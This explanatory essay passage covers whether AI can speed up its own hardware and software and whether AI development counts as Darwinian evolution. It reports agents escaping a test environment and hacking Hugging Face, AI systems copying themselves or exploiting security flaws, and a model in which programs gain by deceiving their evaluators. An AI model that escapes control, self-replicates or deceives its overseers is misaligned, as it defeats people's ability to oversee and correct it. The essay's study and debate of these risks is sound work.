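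Jalapeño itself is a good chip. OpenAI measured it doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three public models. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests, thought Rubin was a fairer comparison because it uses the same new generation of memory. Jalapeño produced more text per unit of power than Rubin and about the same amount per dollar. These tests were fairly simple, and the chip has not yet been tried on the long, many-step tasks that AI agents perform.

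A first chip that can compete with Nvidia's is an unusual achievement, but Nvidia's engineers use AI too. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, so the models that helped design it are much weaker than those of late 2026. OpenAI's second- and third-generation chips should be a better guide to what current models can do.

### Faster engineers and replaced engineers

Synopsys and Cadence supply much of the software that chip engineers use, and both sell tools that automatically search for better designs. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* collects results from their customers. Samsung used a Synopsys tool on a chip for its newest manufacturing process and reported 12% more performance, 25% less power and 5% less area. One engineer at Renesas, a Japanese chip maker, took ten days to finish a job that had previously taken several engineers several months.

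Cadence's tool had contributed to more than a thousand tape-outs, up from 180 two years earlier. Some customers find only that its results are no worse than those of careful manual tuning. According to the essay, these tools rely mostly on search methods that predate chatbots. Engineers still set the targets, choose the architecture and decide which results to accept.

Language models are now used in verification, where a missed mistake can lead to a faulty tape-out that costs millions of dollars and delays a chip by months. In June 2026 Cadence announced an agent that it calls fully autonomous. Leodex's *Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent cuts chip verification from weeks to hours* (2026) repeats the company's figure, a 40-fold reduction that turns a five-week process into less than a day. Customers were due to get early access in the second half of the year. Even if the figure holds for every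 kind of verification, and verification takes half the design schedule, design would be only about twice as fast overall.

Writing the logic of a whole chip was much harder for AI in 2025. A research leader at Nvidia reported that year that models passed more than 70% of a set of small exercises but only 10% to 40% of more realistic ones. Models have become much better at programming since then, so these scores are probably a poor measure of what they can do now. But the gap between the scores shows why success on a module of a hundred lines didn't predict success on a chip with billions of transistors.

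Replacing engineers with AI would affect costs more predictably than schedules. Sequoia Capital says that designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process costs $600–650 million, and that human labour accounts for 50–70% of design costs. If AI did all that work for almost nothing, the same budget would pay for two or three designs. Companies could then afford chips for narrower purposes, such as a single family of AI models, but they would still have to wait for a factory to make them.

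Investors expect a lot from AI chip design. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which plans to use AI to speed up chip development. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports that the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after its launch. Nvidia's venture arm took part in the round. Sequoia, which supplied the figures on costs and design times, is also an investor, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Anthropic has confirmed that it wants to design chips too, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft already do.

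### Better designs and better factories

A chip can improve because engineers arrange its transistors better or because the factory makes better transistors. Comparing Jalapeño and Rubin shows how much the arrangement matters, because their main dies are about the same size and are made with the same process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Rubin can do 17.5 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second using 900 to 1,150 watts, while Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion using 700 watts.

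Design changes can bring quick gains. OpenAI had a revised Jalapeño chip in the factory by August 2026, and expected it to do about 25% more work per watt than the first samples. But rearranging the same transistors can improve a chip only so much. Better transistors need new materials, machines and factory methods, which engineers have to test physically.

Faster chips already speed up part of chip manufacturing. Light spreads as it passes through the mask used to print a circuit, so software has to calculate a mask pattern that compensates. Nvidia moved this calculation from ordinary processors to its own graphics chips. By the company's figures, 500 of its servers can replace 40,000 older ones, and a mask that used to take two weeks is ready overnight. The gain comes from running an existing kind of calculation on faster machines, and the factory still takes as long as before to print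 the wafers.

AI may outpace chip designers more easily than it outpaces the people who improve chip manufacturing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a factory can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia immediately. But factories can't use an improvement from ASML, the Dutch company behind the most advanced printing machines, until the new machines are built and installed.

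### How fast hardware improves now

To improve chips faster than engineers do, an AI would have to beat the industry's existing pace. Epoch AI measures that pace by dividing the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, this performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

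The pace looks the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over the nine years. Any acceleration of chip design by AI tools had not appeared in these figures by 2025. It could hardly have done so, because the chips on sale that year came from designs begun well before, and Jalapeño will not reach large-scale production until 2027.

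Some cost savings come from business arrangements. Epoch AI's figures show Google's TPU v6e offering about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but they compare what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges customers, which includes Nvidia's profit. Shan and colleagues likewise attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margins. These savings do not compound, because an AI company can save a supplier's profit only once.

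Total computing power grows much faster than performance per dollar, mainly because companies keep spending more. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose roughly 16-fold, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in that 2.5-fold annual growth, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

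A third measure, *agentic inference capacity*, has grown faster still. It is roughly how much work AI agents could do on the world's chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the amount of agent work each unit of arithmetic supports grew about 1.8-fold. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip often has to wait for data from memory, so a chip with faster memory can do much more of this work even if its arithmetic is no faster.

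| Measure | Growth per year | From spending | From better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | none | 1.5-fold |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold |

The split is approximate because the measures cover different periods, and the last row assumes spending grew at the same rate in both. Some of the 2.7 may come from the software that runs on the chips. One year's growth can also reflect the arrival of a new generation of chips, and may not continue.

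Genewein and colleagues also use the number 2.5, but for the yearly growth in investment over the past decade. In their account, investment grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware improved 1.5-fold, for combined growth of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's expansion depended even more on adding data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Its computing power per watt therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

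To improve chips faster than engineers do, an AI would have to beat the industry's rate of technical improvement, which is about 1.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year, depending on the kind of work the chips do. An AI that only persuaded its owners to buy more chips would not be redesigning its hardware, whichever measure is used.

### Whether better chips can speed up chip research

Davidson and colleagues distinguish two feedback loops through hardware. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does all the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The resulting better chips run more and better AI researchers, which improve the chips further. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

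For the technology loop, they estimate the returns to research, as Eth and Davidson did for software. A value above one again favours acceleration. They report that each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys.

This seems to conflict with the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad's objection to self-improving hardware relies on. That figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists.

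The two findings are consistent. Research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. Effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep Moore's law going. That was a burden for companies, which had to hire people, but the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster if it rose along with computing power.

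But research effort includes equipment as well as thinking. Bloom and his colleagues divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so an expensive test machine counts as many researchers. Suppose thinking and equipment each make up half of the effort, and each can partly replace the other. Doubling the thinking alone would then raise total effort by about 41% and produce about two and a half doublings of chips instead of five. It would produce less than one doubling if thinking made up less than a fifth of the effort. If researchers also need more physical experiments to make progress, extra thinking would soon stop helping, as in the pessimistic version of the compute bottleneck.

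Davidson and colleagues allow for this and for approaching physical limits, and give the technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. They put the chance at about 50% for software alone and about 75% for the two together. They call these estimates very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

Acceleration could still be slow at first. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. If AI cut design time to zero, and each generation doubled performance per dollar and took a year to produce in quantity, performance per dollar would double every year instead of every 1.7 years, the rate engineers achieve now. Production time would then limit the rate of improvement, like the fixed fabrication delay in the earlier illustration.

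The pace of improvement would also depend on chip factories, since no one can double performance every year for long by rearranging the same transistors. Davidson and colleagues think that chips of the current kind could improve about 100-fold, which would take less than seven years at one doubling a year. They estimate that more radical technologies could improve chips about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation needs to erase a bit.

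### Factories, robots and power

The production loop does not require better chips. If robots could build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues therefore give this loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, higher than for either of the other loops, even though they expect it to start last and run slowest at first. It resembles population growth in human history more than an improvement in the brain.

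They point out that fruit flies take about a week to grow from egg to adult and that a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a fly population can double its number of brains in little more than a day. They infer that it may be physically possible to double the supply of computing hardware within days. They admit that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make. But evolution did not select for producing computing power as fast as possible, so designed machines might do better.

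The fly shows that matter can organise itself into a working brain in a week, but it starts as an egg that already contains the machinery for building a fly, and it lives on food made by other organisms. A chip factory needs extremely pure materials, precise optics and machines from hundreds of suppliers. To match the fly, engineers would probably have to invent a completely different way of making chips, and current factories provide little evidence about how long that would take.

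Today's bottlenecks are more ordinary. Factories take years to build, and the printing machines they use are among the most complicated products made. Electricity can be just as hard to get. Shan and colleagues write that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Connecting a large site to the grid can take so long that some companies install their own gas turbines. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt helps at once, because it has the same effect as 50% more power, but the next data centre still needs its own supply.

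Both hardware loops also depend on companies in several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so outsiders would have more chances to notice and interrupt them than a software explosion inside one company.

Davidson and colleagues consider several ways the loops could combine. In one, AI improves its software about 1,000-fold very quickly and then slows down. Further progress then depends on new chips and factories, which arrive slowly at first and faster later. In another, the software improves a million-fold or more within months. The resulting AI finds much faster ways to build factories, so the delays shrink before progress noticeably slows.

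## Whether AI development is evolution at all

Some biologists and AI researchers go beyond comparing AI development to evolution and claim that AI systems already form an evolving population, or soon will, in the same sense as bacteria or finches. If they are right, selection could give AI systems traits that nobody chose, and might do so much faster than it ever changed animals.

### The conditions for selection

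The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set them out as follows:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
- Heredity: offspring tend to share the traits that made their parents successful.

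These conditions do not require DNA or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the paper that started the present dispute, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems competing in a market will meet all of them. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or animals that return favours. Hendrycks thought those circumstances were unlikely to exist between people and much more capable AI systems, so he expected competition to favour systems that seek power for themselves.

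AI development does seem to meet the conditions, but not in the way animals do.

| Condition | In current AI development | Difference from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies build many models, and users give them different instructions and tools | Digital copying makes hardly any errors, so most changes are deliberate |
| Differential reproduction | Developers build on what works and abandon what fails | People decide what to copy and run |
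| Heredity | New systems reuse older code, data and methods | Features also spread between unrelated systems |

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately met all three conditions in an experiment. Each population had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents earned 100 units of currency for any answer to an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. One market fined them 500 units for a mistake, and another charged them one unit for every token they wrote. The experimenters replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable survivor's.

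Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, the agents ended up writing about half as much, and their accuracy fell to 10%. Selection for short answers also made the arithmetic worse, because agents that wrote less made more mistakes, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The agents could not have planned these changes, because they had no memory and never learned the market's rules or their own results.

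Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from the rewording itself. In a third group, the experimenters removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model stayed the same throughout, and the successful instructions were to work step by step and check calculations, so selection mainly brought out an ability the model already had.

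Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that evolution comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases of evolution, individuals inherit traits only from their parents, and most variations are small. AI engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, make large leaps, and copy ideas from their rivals. The more they do so, the less natural selection explains, because a feature can then spread even if the system that first had it leaves no descendants.

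AI development is therefore evolution by the minimal definition. But a process can meet that definition whether it is fast or slow, and whether it produces obedient or selfish systems.

### How fast an AI population could evolve

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* about *evolvable AI*, which they define in their abstract (reproduced by The Living Library) as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may soon emerge from current trends.

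*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons why such evolution could be much faster than biological evolution. AI systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired, and they could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Agents already inherit acquired knowledge when they read another agent's notes, and Turing expected deliberate changes to work better than random ones.

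Borrowing could further speed up AI self-improvement, since a coding agent can take a finished tool from an unrelated program and use it the same day. Boudry and Friederich point out that bacteria often take up genes from other bacteria, but most animals get nearly all their genes from their parents. The limits on how many bits selection can add per generation do not apply to AI, because information can reach the next generation without any individual having to die or reproduce.

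In 1991, Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution, which would then far outpace biological evolution because they could pass on acquired traits and design their innovations. Lo and Zhao (2026) turned this prediction into a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. The model gives the number of generations a population needs to adapt after a change in the environment makes most of its members' behavior unsuitable.

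With selection alone, a population adapts only if some individuals already behave suitably and outbreed the rest, because the model leaves out mutation. With inherited learning, each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes the improvement on. In what Lo and Zhao call *agent-directed* evolution, each generation also tries several variants of itself and keeps the best before it learns. The table applies their model to illustrative numbers.

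| How the population adapts | Assumption | Generations needed to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | One individual in a million starts with the best behaviour and leaves 20% more offspring | about 88 |
| Inherited learning | Each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap | at most 11 |
| Inherited learning and search | Each generation first tries very many variants, none of which can close more than half the gap | about 3 |

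Inherited learning can be slower than selection. If each generation closed only a hundredth of the gap, learning would need about 230 generations, and selection would take fewer. Searching among more variants always helps in this model, but on a hard problem the benefit soon levels off. In the last row, even a million variants could at most halve the gap before learning begins.

The model measures speed in generations, so the speed in years depends on what is reproducing. An agent can rewrite a set of instructions in seconds. Training a new leading AI model can take months, and developing a new chip takes even longer. Fast evolution of instructions or code therefore does not imply equally fast evolution of the models and chips that run them.

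Lo and Zhao give an example of how fast a search can be when each attempt is quick. Roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier, sharing findings and building on the most promising ones. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours formalising it in Lean. The proof improved during those 88 hours, but the agents did not become a new generation of AI.

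The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator can tell which is best. Lo and Zhao show that when the evaluator has the wrong target, a population that searches harder reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, and its measured performance improves throughout. Selection on real results can correct the mistake, but it may take a long time.

### Breeders and ecosystems

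Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide which systems are good and control which ones reproduce. In an *ecosystem* scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not people want it to.

Ecosystems of this kind already exist inside closed simulations. In Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites, deception and arms races without anyone asking for them. Nobody even has to write the first self-copying program. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Richards (2026) started with random 32-byte programs that interacted in pairs, and self-copying programs emerged. Programs that could evaluate a polynomial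 got more chances to interact, and the abilities to copy and to calculate evolved together.

Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI development to domestication. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a species counted as domesticated in the 19th century if people controlled its reproduction, and many modern definitions keep this criterion. Companies, customers and regulators want AI systems that are helpful and obedient, so competition rewards these traits. Competition need not favour aggression if people decide what counts as fit.

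Müller and colleagues find this comparison with animal breeding falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which do not help an animal escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Any imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Where developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, so no single breeder is in charge.

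Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners made countless separate decisions, which produced a great variety of crops and dogs rather than one dangerous kind. If criminals breed AI for fraud, he attributes the harm to human intentions, not blind evolution. He also points out that chess programs, which people have selected for ability for decades, now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control.

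Chess is a weak test of the objection, though, because skill at chess does not help a program mislead its owner or copy itself to another computer, whereas skill at persuasion or programming could. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also shows that people can completely control reproduction and still get a trait they did not want. Their token market is a warning for any company that selects mainly for low cost, especially if nobody checks the answers.

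The two sides continued the argument in *PNAS* in July 2026. In a commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to do so. They did not yet consider this evolution, but said it opens the way to an ecosystem.

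Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, granted that people will have to judge AI by its behaviour but noted that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The precedent is less comforting for rare failures, because a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, while the harm from one dog that turns on its owner stays local.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The escape shows that agents can act outside their developers' control, but not that they can form an evolving ecosystem, which would require them to produce copies that inherit changes and compete with each other over many generations.

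Both sides want to keep self-replicating AI out of the open internet. Boudry thinks an escape will probably happen at some point, but that it would lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt the escaped ones. He allows that this defence would fail if an escaped AI improved so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible. His argument will therefore not persuade anyone who expects AI to improve itself that quickly.

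In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose a reproducible test to measure a deployed AI system's ability to evolve, so that regulators would know when to restrict its replication.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025), a population of coding agents that rewrite their own programs. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that work join the archive and can become parents.

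Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The table compares the parts of the process with those of natural selection.

| Part of the process | In the Darwin Gödel Machine | Who or what controls it |
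|---|---|---|
| Variation | Changes to an agent's code, including its tools and way of working | A language model |
| Heredity | The new agent starts from its parent's code | The system's program |
| Selection | Scores on programming tasks | People, who chose the tasks |
| Fixed throughout | The language model, the tasks and the chips | People |

Müller and colleagues see this system as a step towards an ecosystem because its search is open-ended and the agents also get better at modifying code. Boudry replies that people set the tests, which largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right about control, since none of the agents can choose its own test or obtain more computing power by copying itself. But an AI now designs the variants instead of people, which makes this an unusual kind of breeding. A dog breeder chooses among puppies that vary by chance.

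The gains are evidence that software can improve itself on fixed hardware, but they are narrow. The process does not improve the chips or teach the language model anything. Better tools and working methods can get more out of the model, but its existing abilities limit how far the process can go.

Later systems have extended the method. Lo and Zhao mention AIDE², an AI research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the results, and work that applies self-improvement to groups of agents. An agent good enough at research might eventually help train a better language model, and then the model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed, would start to change too. Each generation would probably take much longer.

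### Why designed descendants need not be fitter

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows why evolution may not make populations ever fitter when AI systems design their successors. In the model, a program's *fitness* is the amount of computation that people give to its descendants, which determines how many there are. People control fitness but not what each program designs.

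Harris begins with the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If *f* is fitness, *z* is the trait, and angle brackets mean an average over the population, then

Δ⟨z⟩ = Cov(f, z)/⟨f⟩ + ⟨f(z′ − z)⟩/⟨f⟩.

The first term on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the effect of imperfect inheritance. *z′* is the average value of the trait among an individual's offspring, so this term is negative if offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents.

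If the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, the inheritance term disappears and the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, named after the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher.

Suppose half the programs in a population have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts that the average will rise by 1/2. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. The next generation has three programs of fitness 3 for every one of fitness 1, so its average is 2.5.

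Now suppose that the fitter programs design successors with a fitness of only 2. Selection still adds 0.5, but three-quarters of the new generation are one point less fit than their parents, which subtracts 0.75. Average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75, even though the fitter programs had more descendants.

In animals, mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, so a population usually settles into a balance between selection and harmful mutations. Harris expects that an AI program, by contrast, may design a successor that has little in common with it, and that later designs are very unlikely to return to the original. He therefore represents the possible designs as an endless tree in which each program leads only to new ones. If every branch leads to something worse, average fitness can keep falling towards zero.

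In this model, a program's long-run success depends on how good it is at designing successors, so a temporary loss of fitness can be a step towards later success. For example, if a program leaves three descendants and every later member of its line leaves one, the line stays at three members per generation. Another program might leave only one descendant, but if every later member of its line leaves two, that line grows from one to two to four, overtakes the first in the third generation and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

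Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any reachable program can have if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a *locked* copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself. He calls the second condition *η-locking*.

The table shows the effect on a line whose fitness starts at 4 and halves with every new design. In the last column, half of each unlocked program's descendants are locked copies.

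| Generation | Average fitness without locked copies | Average fitness with locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.85 |

The new designs are just as bad in both columns. But the locked copies of the original reproduce faster than anything designed later, so they take over and the average rises back towards 4. If a later design had reached a fitness of 5, its locked copies would have taken over instead.

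Even if each program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever, because that successor's own descendants may be worse. The upper limit also matters, because without one, a new design might be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the older copies, even if many of those offspring are failures.

Developers already do something like locking when they keep old versions of their models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also preserves successful agents when their offspring fail. A permanent decline therefore seems unlikely as long as people keep good versions and continue to run them. But Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, while a real model can lose users as soon as a rival improves. His tree also leaves out merging programs and reusing older parts, forms of borrowing that could make AI evolution especially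 fast.

Higher fitness may not be what people want. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns through real capability and what it earns by deceiving the people who judge it. A program that earns 4 through capability and 2 through deception then beats an honest one that earns 5. Harris proves that if capability and deception evolve independently, and the conditions for rising fitness hold, the population approaches the maximum of both.

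The result depends on deception benefiting the programs that use it. Boudry argues that it currently does not, because companies retrain models that seem deceptive. But retraining would make deception a disadvantage only when companies notice it, so a program that deceived its judges without being caught would still benefit.

Harris suggests using automatic tests rather than human judgment to decide which programs reproduce. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing the task properly, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human evaluator. SWE-bench uses automatic tests in this way to check whether software runs correctly after an AI repairs it. It is much harder to write a test that checks whether an AI gives honest advice.
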